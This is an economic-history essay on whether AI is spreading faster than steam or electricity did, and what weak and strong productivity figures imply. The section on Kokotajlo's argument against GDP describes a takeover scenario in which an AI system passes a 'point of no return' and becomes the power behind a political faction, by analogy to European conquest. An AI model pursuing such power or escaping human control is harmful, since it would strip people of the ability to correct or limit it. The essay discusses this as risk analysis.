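The British case supports choosing a number like 0.8 only for a technology that spreads about as slowly as steam did. The faster AI spreads, the less reason the British case gives to discount weak growth figures. Enthusiasts who say AI is spreading at unprecedented speed therefore can't easily dismiss weak figures on the grounds that steam's were weak too.

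The starting belief matters at least as much as the figures.

| Belief before | After weak figures, slow diffusion (0.8) | After weak figures, fast diffusion (0.3) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 46% | 24% |
| 90% | 88% | 74% |

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society come mainly from different views of history and different time frames, and much less from disputes over technical facts. If so, people on each side will use different numbers in every part of this calculation, and no single release of productivity figures will make them agree.

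In practice nobody is sure how fast a new technology's effects should appear. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 25% to a fast transformation, 25% to a slow one and 50% to an ordinary technology. If the probability of weak figures in each case is the same as before, seeing weak figures changes these to 10%, 27% and 63%. The probability of a fast transformation falls by more than half, while that of a slow one rises slightly. Weak figures are therefore much stronger evidence against a fast transformation than against a transformation of any kind.

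Strong figures would be more informative, because fewer people expect them. In the slow case, they have a 20% chance of appearing if the technology is transformative and a 5% chance if it is ordinary, so seeing them would raise belief that it is transformative from 50% to 80%. If unrelated causes produced strong figures 15% of the time instead of 5%, belief would rise only to 57%. Frey points out that US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and has had only one brief burst since, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Computers get most of the credit, but anyone promoting a different invention at the time could have pointed to the same burst.

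### How long the excuse lasts

Repeating the calculation for every weak year would overstate the evidence, because the years are not independent. If steam was too expensive for most mills in 1775, it was going to be too expensive in 1776 as well, so the second weak year added almost no new information. It is better to estimate how likely the whole run of weak years is. If ten weak years in a row have a probability of 0.7 for a transformative technology and 0.9 for an ordinary one, belief that the technology is transformative falls from 50% to 44%. Ten separate rounds at 0.8 against 0.95 would take it to 15%.

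The answer also depends on the starting date. Britain had sixty years of weak productivity growth before 1830 if we count from Watt's patent of 1769, and more than a century if we count from Newcomen's engine of 1712. For AI, we might count from the first research programmes in the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Almost any technology would have weak figures four years after its launch, so the probability of seeing them is close to 1 whether or not the technology will eventually raise growth substantially, and such early figures are almost worthless as evidence.

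Britain became a better precedent for explaining away weak growth figures when historians revised its own. In the estimates of the early 1980s, TFP growth jumped about three decades after Watt's patent. Someone relying on them would have expected a transformative technology to show up in the statistics within a generation or so. The current estimates delay most of the jump by about half a century.

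But Britain is a single case, and 0.8 can't be calculated from one case. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses a paper by the economist Charles Jones, compares US income per person since 1870 with a line that rises by 2% a year. The Great Depression is easy to see on such a graph, but the arrival of electricity, cars or computers isn't, because long-run growth stayed close to the line throughout. Perhaps it did so because each new technology replaced an older one whose contribution was fading. Growth might have slowed without electricity, for example, but we can't tell from the graph, because there is no America without electricity to compare.

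### The technologies nobody remembers

People who defend AI against weak growth figures usually cite steam, electricity and computers. Historians have studied the early years of these three technologies so closely because they succeeded. Few people have calculated how much unsuccessful technologies, such as passenger airships and supersonic airliners, added to national productivity growth.

Leaving out the failures makes weak figures look more promising than they are. Imagine 100 inventions that enthusiasts have called revolutionary, of which five really are. Using the probabilities from the slow case, four of the five have weak early figures, and so do about 90 of the other 95. Someone who picks an invention with weak figures from this group has about a 4% chance of picking one that matters:

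$$\frac{4}{4 + 90} \approx 4\%$$

A historian who studies only the five successes will correctly find that 80% of them had weak early figures, but would be wrong to treat that 80% as the chance that a technology with weak figures will succeed. Nobody knows the true numbers, because nobody keeps a record of failed general-purpose technologies.

So we can use the British case to answer an objection to a technology, but not as evidence in the technology's favour. Growth figures could provide such evidence only if they showed a pattern that is more common among transformative technologies than among ordinary ones. In a comment on a post about AI forecasting, Matthew Barnett suggested one such pattern, quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. The textbook describes an early dip in output and productivity, like the one in the productivity J-curve. If, for example,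 productivity dipped in 30% of transformative cases and 15% of ordinary ones, seeing a dip would raise the estimated probability that a technology is transformative from 50% to 67%. But recessions and bad harvests also cause dips, so we would also want direct evidence that firms were spending heavily on reorganisation.

We know more about AI than we would about an invention picked at random from a list of 100, because we can look at what the systems do, what a task costs and how many people pay for it. The case for AI has to rest on this kind of evidence. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, even though they expect far less growth than many people in the industry do.

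Rapid growth in a single indicator can also mislead. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and based a "Law of Acceleration" on it. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Some people who worry about AI think growth figures are the wrong thing to watch, whether strong or weak. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, focuses on what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities and take different amounts of time to arrive, so either could come years before the other. Kokotajlo compares predicting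 AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

AI might become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, it probably has to be cheaper than human workers in a great many jobs, but Kokotajlo suggests that a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Growth might also take longer, because new products need testing and factories, and newcomers must overcome the advantages of established firms. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it would add little to output.

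Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so a ruler in Asia or Africa who waited for growth figures to rise before worrying about Europe would have waited far too long.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. The UK's population had grown by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied with figures for world GDP, in which an observer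 would first have recognised a new, faster kind of growth in roughly 1700. He thought the point of no return had already passed by then, but he accepted that the Industrial Revolution was weaker support than he had believed for a long gap between that point and recognisably faster growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed more fundamentally. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. People could use each version to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

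The disagreement seems to me to depend mainly on whether deployment keeps up with invention. If firms need three years to adopt a new system and a dangerous one arrives after one year, the growth figures will still be weak when the danger comes. If firms need only six months, the growth should come first. So the rule that weak figures count more heavily against a technology that spreads quickly needs a qualification, because AI could spread much faster than steam and still produce weak figures if it improves faster than it spreads.

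Kokotajlo admits that his arguments are not conclusive, and his claim is narrower than the title might suggest. In the comments he explains that by a noticeable acceleration he means world growth of about 9% a year or more. A rise from 3% to 5% before the point of no return would be compatible with his view. A weakness of this position is that growth figures can hardly ever count against it, so anyone who adopts it has to find some other observation that would change their mind.

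### Crawford and Garfinkel on slow transitions

In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford uses the history of steam to argue that major technologies take a long time to spread. An astute observer of Newcomen's engine in 1712 might have predicted that engines would one day power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The observer would have been right, but two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not machinery that turns. For a while, the best way to run a factory with it was to pump water uphill and let the water drive a wheel.

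Crawford's horses are also an example of an indicator that at first moved in the opposite direction to a technology's eventual effect. A US agricultural census of 1860 remarked on an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to haul them to and from the station, so more railways meant more work for horses. Someone who judged the steam engine by counting horses in 1860 would have concluded, correctly for that period, that it was not replacing them, but would have been badly wrong about the following century.

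If Crawford is right, growth figures will probably stay weak for decades even when a technology is transformative. He guesses that the AI transition will take that long, though he calls eventual sustained double-digit growth "not-crazy". Part of his argument already looks dated. In 2024 he listed little memory and poor ability to plan among AI's shortcomings, and both have improved a great deal in two years, whereas the steam engine took most of a century to go from pumping water to pulling trains. His argument that whole systems must be redesigned around the new machine is stronger.

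In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) reaches a similar view of the early years by looking at electricity and the digital computer. General-purpose technologies usually change economies, armies and politics, but various frictions mean they do so gradually and at different times in different places. Garfinkel adds that AI, unlike electricity, might eventually replace human labour in most areas. In that case, the closest comparisons are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

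Early growth figures can barely distinguish between two hypotheses about AI. If AI is only as transformative as electricity, the figures should be weak in its first years. They might also be weak if AI will later replace most labour but can't do so yet.

In the earlier *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined a model in which growth speeds up without limit as the economy gets larger. He found that fitting the model to more recent data could remove this prediction, and that the model probably overstated how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. He concluded that there was less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose. But he also thought it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a shift from one kind of growth to another. Growth figures would give plenty of warning of a steady acceleration,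 but they might give very little warning of such a shift.

### What counts as transformative

People often define transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Weak growth figures don't rule out transformative AI under this definition, because growth was also weak during the Industrial Revolution. Output per hour in Britain grew by less than 0.5% a year in every part of the period from 1760 to 1830. AI could in principle be transformative even if productivity grew by less than 1% a year for decades.

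Other people define it by a growth rate, such as world output rising by 20% or 30% in a year. Britain never came close to growing that fast. Rinehart points out that even at its strongest, British growth was only about as fast as American growth between 2000 and 2025. Someone who saw only the two growth rates could not tell which country was having an industrial revolution.

Someone looking at slow growth figures could recognise a revolution if they also saw the earlier figures. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in British GDP per person at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, and at 1.02% by 1850. That was slow by modern standards but about fifteen times as fast as before. The recent American figure shows no such acceleration. Rinehart's comparison is therefore good evidence that a revolution doesn't need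 fast growth, but it gives no reason to think that America is having a revolution. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024), Rinehart argues that AI can revolutionise the world without explosive growth.

Nearly every forecast that economists take seriously falls between the definitions. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Coyle discusses three growth scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. The table compares them with the British record.

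| | GDP growth (% a year) | Years for GDP to double |
|---|---:|---:|
| Britain, 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 43 |
| Britain, 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 29 |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 2.4 | 29 |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 5.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4 | 5 |
| A 20% test | 20 | 4 |
| A 30% test | 30 | 3 |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among workers in "cognitive" jobs. The scenario fails both tests, though most people living through it would surely call it transformative.

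If a technology counts as transformative only when it raises growth to 20%, then growth of 3% proves that AI is not transformative yet. It is harder to tell whether AI will be transformative in ten years, because growth could take different paths. If growth rose smoothly from 2% to 20% over ten years, multiplying by about 1.26 each year, it would reach 5% after four years. Growth of 2% at that point would be strong evidence against this path, but not against a sudden jump later.

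Kokotajlo had heard a version of this argument by 2020. People told him that anyone who thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 must also think world growth had nearly a 50% chance of reaching 8% a year by 2025. He rejected the inference. World growth in 2025 was about 3%, which gave people who accepted the inference good reason to think transformative AI by 2032 was less likely, but gave Kokotajlo no such reason.

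The best-known growth definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It describes transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", or from about 3% a year to about 30%. The definition avoids the problem in a different way, by assuming that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. If firms are slow to adopt it, AI could satisfy the definition while measured growth stays at 3%, and economists would have to estimate what it could do from trials in the firms that had already adopted it.

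## Is AI spreading through the economy faster than steam did?

AI is spreading much faster than steam did. A quarter of American businesses were using it within about four years of ChatGPT's release, whereas steam was still irrelevant to most of the British economy in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. AI is also getting cheaper far faster than steam ever did. But most people who use AI use it lightly, and economists can't yet separate its effect on US productivity from other influences.

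### How many people use AI, and how much

Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870, according to the 2002 paper by Crafts. By 1907 it had 9.65 million. Steam power therefore doubled every 12 to 15 years for more than a century. (The 2004 version has 165,000 for 1830, which makes no real difference.)

Steam and water power did much of the same work, so steam's share of their combined horsepower is a rough guide to its share of the market. Steam supplied about 23% of that horsepower in 1800 and half in 1830. But in 1870, steam engines still made up only about 2.5% of Britain's capital stock, and farming and most services hardly used them.

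AI has no unit as convenient as horsepower. Computing capacity comes closest, but AI companies use a lot of it to research and train new models, so it is a poor measure of customer use. Sales are a better guide. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At the rate steam power grew between 1800 and 1830, a twelvefold increase would have taken 48 years. Anthropic may have won some customers from its rivals, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast as a group.

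Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely because surveys use different questions. By late 2024 AI had spread faster among American adults than personal computers or the internet had at comparable stages, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). The table shows use at work. The first two rows come from a tracker cited in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the next two from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the last two from Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

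| Who | When | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| US workers | November 2024 | Use generative AI at work | 31% |
| US workers | November 2025 | Use generative AI at work | 41% |
| US employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Use AI at work every day | 16% |
| US businesses | Reported in December 2026 | Use AI | 25% |
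| Computing and publishing businesses | Reported in December 2026 | Use AI | Over 60% |

Only about three in ten employees who use AI at work use it every day. The Census Bureau's survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, so a firm where one person consults a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. But large firms are more likely to use AI (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*), so the quarter of businesses that use it probably employ more than a quarter of workers.

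*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and similarly found that AI was already widespread in their firms but its use was shallow. The executives also thought AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' own figures showed.

A mill that had steam power relied on it every working day, because an engine cost £60 per horsepower, too much to spend on something used a few times a year. An AI account costs little, so people can open one and rarely use it. Counting users therefore exaggerates AI's lead over steam, but the lead itself is hard to dispute. Even if we count only people who use AI every day, it has reached about one employee in six in four years.

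### The price of AI and the price of steam

The cost of steam power for a textile mill near Manchester did not fall between 1800 and 1830, and by 1870 it had fallen by a factor of about 2.5. Crafts remarks that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI gets cheaper by steam's seventy-year factor in a little over four months. One of Epoch's examples is steeper still. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. (A 13-fold yearly fall would come to about 47-fold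 over 18 months.)

Carollo and colleagues cite a lower figure for one part of this process, with better algorithms making models about three times as efficient each year. Even a threefold yearly fall would match steam's seventy-year fall in about ten months, so the comparison doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

These estimates hold the quality of the work constant, but when last year's model becomes almost free, many customers buy this year's instead. Soto and colleagues also warn against comparing prices per token, the small unit of text AI companies usually charge for, because a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish a task. The boom in data centre construction has also raised the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips, and Carollo and colleagues find that these increases have been large enough to raise US inflation. A firm's total bill for AI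 can therefore easily rise even as the price of any particular task falls sharply.

The model is also only part of the cost of a task. Suppose it costs $1 to draft a contract with AI and $20 to have a lawyer check it. If the price of the draft falls 13-fold, to 8 cents, the total cost of the contract falls by only about 4%.

### The wait for a payoff has shortened

Crafts used the same kind of growth accounting to compare steam with electricity and computing. The table shows what each technology added to annual growth in labour productivity. For steam before 1830 it uses the later, slightly higher estimate, and for 1830–1860 it includes railways.

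| Technology | Period | Contribution (points a year) | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.24 | About a fifth |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.54 | 25% |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.61 | 45% |
| Computing and communications, US | 1991–1995 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Computing and communications, US | 1996–1999 | 1.45 | 56% |

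(The 0.68 points for computing in 1974–1990 that Crafts used in the comparison with steam's peak comes from a later version of the estimates.)

Later technologies brought larger gains, and brought them sooner. The main gains from steam took about 80 years to arrive, and those from electricity about 40. The first commercial computers went on sale in the early 1950s, and computers were adding 0.61 points a year by 1974–1990, a delay of roughly 20 to 30 years. If the delay halved again, the gains from AI would arrive 10 to 15 years after its start. But three cases are very few to extrapolate from, and the estimate depends on which start date is chosen. The gains would arrive in the mid-2030s if AI started with ChatGPT's release, or about now if it started with the machine learning of the early 2010s.

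Crafts expected AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did. He argued that Western countries now exploit new technologies faster because they have better science, spend more on research and have more sophisticated capital markets (quoted in University of Sussex, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, 2021).

### Why American factories waited for electricity

The best-known explanation of electricity's delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who wrote in 1990 about the "dynamo", an early name for the electric generator. Before electricity, a factory's steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron shaft, usually fixed to the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to each machine, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. The shaft kept turning even when only a few machines were working, and friction wasted a good deal of power.

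The first factory owners to adopt electricity often just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed the work little. The larger gains came when owners fitted a small motor to each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

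To get all this, an owner usually needed a new factory. Many of the old ones still worked well, so it made little sense to scrap them early. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The fuel savings also depended on the layout, because wires and motors used energy more efficiently than belts except in very simple arrangements (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*).

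In Crafts's accounts, electricity's 0.54 points a year consist of 0.24 from investment in electrical equipment, 0.06 from rising productivity in the electrical industry itself, and 0.24 from spillovers, meaning the productivity gains in factories that switched from shafts to wires. This suggests that reorganising the factory added roughly as much as the equipment did.

### Faster spread gives a shorter, sharper boost

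How fast a technology spreads affects how much it adds to productivity growth each year, as well as when. Suppose an invention will eventually make an economy 4% more productive. If it takes 40 years to spread, it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to notice. If it takes five years, it adds 0.8 points a year, more than electricity or early computing did, but the boost ends after those five years because everyone already has the invention.

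Baily and colleagues call this the "light bulb" pattern. Better lighting made most workplaces more productive, but once they all had it, it stopped adding to growth. The dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and led people to invent new products and ways of working. Baily and colleagues also describe a third kind of invention, such as the microscope, which makes research itself more productive and so can raise growth for longer still. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

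Even if generative AI is a general-purpose technology like the dynamo, it may leave the growth rate unchanged. Earlier waves of computing helped produce the growth that Americans now regard as normal, and their effects are fading. Baily and colleagues point out that generative AI must replace that lost growth before it can raise the overall rate.

### Recent US productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is a rise of about 0.9% over the three months. In manufacturing, the annualised rate was only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

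Productivity figures for a single quarter are a poor guide. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. By May, Frey was citing 1.8% for the same quarter. That revision of one percentage point is larger than electricity's contribution to growth in an average year.

Whether 2.1% a year is fast depends on the comparison. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, doubts that there is much improvement to explain, calculating that output per hour rose about 2% in the year to the second quarter, only slightly above the 2004 to 2019 trend. The acceleration that Syverson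 discusses looks larger partly because the comparison begins in 2007, after the computer boom had ended.

Output per hour can also rise without any new technology. If 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and ten each produce $50,000, average output is $95,000. If the ten leave, the average rises to $100,000, though no one produces more than before. The Economist suggests that something like this has happened in the United States, where tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a related explanation. Compared with 2013–2019, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025, while output growth barely changed. Firms may simply have been cutting excess hours left over from the downturn.

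The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that tries to remove some of these effects. It starts from total factor productivity (TFP) and subtracts the effect of utilisation, which is how hard firms work their people and machines. If a factory runs its machines longer and its staff work harder to fill a rush of orders, its output rises, but its technology hasn't improved. The table gives annualised growth rates from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August. The last column shows the average of the four quarters.

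| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output per hour | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.04% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

In these figures, output per hour grew by 2.04%. People and machines working harder contributed 1.51 points, and more capital per hour and a better-qualified workforce contributed about 0.94. The remainder, adjusted TFP, should include better technology, and it fell by 0.42%.

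American technology probably did not get worse. A series that swings from 2.35% to −2.19% within a year is noisy. Spending on reorganisation, which the accounts mostly do not count as investment, would also lower the figures. So would new data centres that are not yet heavily used, because they add to capital before they add much to output. Still, these figures do not support the claim that AI has already produced a productivity boom.

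### Frey's reading and the case against it

Frey bases this sceptical argument on the low adjusted figure. The latest yearly growth rate available in May was 0.2%, and by August it had fallen below zero, which strengthens the argument. Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did, because people must spend time checking its work for plausible errors.

Frey describes the 0.2% as growth in labour productivity, but the series measures TFP, which leaves out capital deepening. In Crafts's accounts, capital deepening made up 0.44 of the 0.61 percentage points that computing contributed between 1974 and 1990. AI could therefore repeat the early record of computers and show up only weakly in the series Frey cites.

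The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same bank's data. Its statistical model treats the economy as switching between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. The estimated probability that the economy was in a fast period at the end of 2025 was about 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP.

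The two measures also diverged during the computer boom, when labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP around the middle of 1996. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising but neither was conclusive, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic signal. We now know a boom was under way, so a weak TFP figure today doesn't rule one out. But we can't judge from one earlier boom how often such a mixed signal is a false alarm. The estimates also stop before the two poor quarters of early 2026.

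Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that AI is already visible in the statistics. They broke down US labour productivity growth by source, counting AI as part of software, and found that software products and software research contributed half of the average annual growth of 2% between 2017 and 2024. Growth was 1.2 percentage points slower between 2012 and 2017, and software accounted for half of that difference too.

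A contribution of one percentage point a year would be larger than electricity's. But most software is not AI, generative AI is a smaller share still, and ChatGPT arrived only in the last two or three years of the period. The result is good evidence that software as a whole has become very important to American growth. It puts a loose upper limit on AI's contribution up to 2024, but doesn't show how much of the one point came from AI.

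### Are the industries that use AI pulling ahead?

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should be speeding up more in industries that use it more. The evidence so far is mixed. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Syverson finds that productivity growth has tended to speed up more in sectors that use more AI. Leaving out retail, which doesn't fit the pattern, more than doubles the strength of the relationship, but Syverson admits that doing so means treading on "thin statistical ice".

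Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity is growing faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and business services, but it was also growing faster there before AI. The gap between the groups has not clearly widened, although it should have if AI were the cause. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found in their main model that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust in an alternative model.

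Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

A rough calculation shows why a real effect could be so hard to see. The Economist says that economists need to know how widely people adopt AI, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task. Gallup's survey answers the first question and part of the second, and the rest of the numbers here are invented. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI every day save 5% of their working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week, while the 37% who use it less often save 0.5%. The average saving is

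$$0.16 \times 5\% \;+\; 0.37 \times 0.5\% \;\approx\; 1\%$$

If workers use all the time AI saves them productively, output per hour is about 1% higher than it would have been without AI. That is 0.25 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release. AI would then already be adding about as much to growth as steam did in the railway age, and more than ten times as much as it did before 1830. But a contribution of that size would be hard to detect when revisions to growth figures can be a full percentage point.

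### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI has had a clearer effect on GDP through investment. Axios reports that Federal Reserve economists estimate AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annualised rate of 2.1%. The spending covers software, data centres, power supply and computing equipment.

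This figure measures how much new AI equipment and software the country produced, whether or not anyone later found a good use for them. It is also smaller than the headline spending suggests because of imports. If a company spends $100 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines this accounting problem. Net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 percentage points off growth in that quarter.

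Britain's railway boom also added to output while the lines were being built, and the lines then carried freight and passengers for many decades. The scale of investment in AI shows that companies expect high demand for it. It would be a mistake to add the 0.73 points to AI's productivity gains or to treat them as a substitute for those gains.

### An industry that doubles every year

In the earlier example, an industry that grew by 8% a year took about 48 years to go from 1% of the economy to a fifth. If it doubled every year instead, while the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, it would take about five years.

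| Year | Industry's share of GDP | Its contribution (points a year) | National growth (% a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22.6 | 24.2 |

With growth this fast, the industry would be too small to notice in the national figures for only a year or two, though this could last longer if it started smaller. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 come to about $68 billion at an annual rate, or roughly 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy. Its own share of US GDP is lower because some of those sales are abroad and much of the money goes to firms that supply its computing. Income from steam engines was about 0.2% of Britain's national income between 1800 and 1830 in Crafts's 2002 estimates, and 0.4% in the later version.

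The table also assumes that the industry's prices don't fall relative to other prices. If its output doubles every year but its prices fall by 40% a year, its sales grow by only 20% a year, and it needs about 20 years to reach a fifth of the economy. If its prices halve each year, its sales don't grow and its share of the economy shrinks.

AI's prices are falling much faster than that. If the price of work of a given quality falls 13-fold in a year, customers spend more on it only if they buy more than 13 times as much. So far they have bought enough additional and better work to keep sales rising. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, but at that pace its sales would still more than quadruple in a year.

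## Does delivery as software remove the causes of Britain's delay?

Delivering AI as software removes one large cause of Britain's delay, because a firm no longer has to buy, install and fuel a machine of its own. AI companies and their suppliers take on much of the construction work instead, and they need chips, data centres and electricity. But firms still have to reorganise their work around AI, and software alone can't do the physical work that makes up much of the economy.

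| Cause of delay in Britain | For a firm that uses AI | For AI companies and their suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Engines were expensive | Mostly gone | They must buy chips and build data centres |
| Coal was expensive far from the mines | Gone | They need a great deal of electricity |
| Mills needed suitable sites | Gone | Data centres need land and grid connections |
| Few people could build and repair engines | Smaller, but firms need people who can check AI's work | They need specialised engineers |
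| Owners had to rebuild and reorganise workplaces | Little to rebuild, but much to reorganise | – |
| Many trades had no use for a steam engine | Smaller, because nearly every industry has office work | – |

### The costs that move to the supplier

Steam power came late to Suffolk partly because ships had to bring the coal. A firm in Suffolk today can use a language model on the same terms as a firm in London, because sending text over a network costs almost nothing.

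Running a model, however, takes computing time and electricity for each request, so suppliers have to keep adding capacity as customers use AI more. In 2023, the economist Eli Dourado pointed out in *Heretical thoughts on AI* that anyone who wants to build a power plant, a transmission line or a mine in the United States faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Computers and the internet had done little to speed up such projects, and Dourado saw no reason to expect more from AI.

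Because construction is concentrated in a few places, a shortage of power for data centres can hold back thousands of customers at once. When one Lancashire mill owner had to wait for an engine, other mills carried on as before. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the supply of capital adjusts slowly between now and 2030, so in its model part of the gain from AI goes to whoever already owns the scarce equipment.

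### Why software could spread faster than any machine

The strongest case for expecting AI to avoid a delay like Britain's is that software is cheap to copy, improvements reach everyone quickly, and AI can help install itself.

Once a company has trained a model, it can serve another customer without retraining it. If training costs $1 billion and 100 million people use the model, training costs $10 per user.

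Improvements can also spread faster through software. A mill owner who bought a steam engine in 1800 had good reason to keep it until it wore out, even if a better one became available. Replacing all 165,000 horsepower of Britain's steam engines in 1830 would have cost about £10 million at that year's prices. An AI company can replace its model for every customer overnight. Firms that built procedures around the old model may need to retest them, but they don't have to scrap any equipment.

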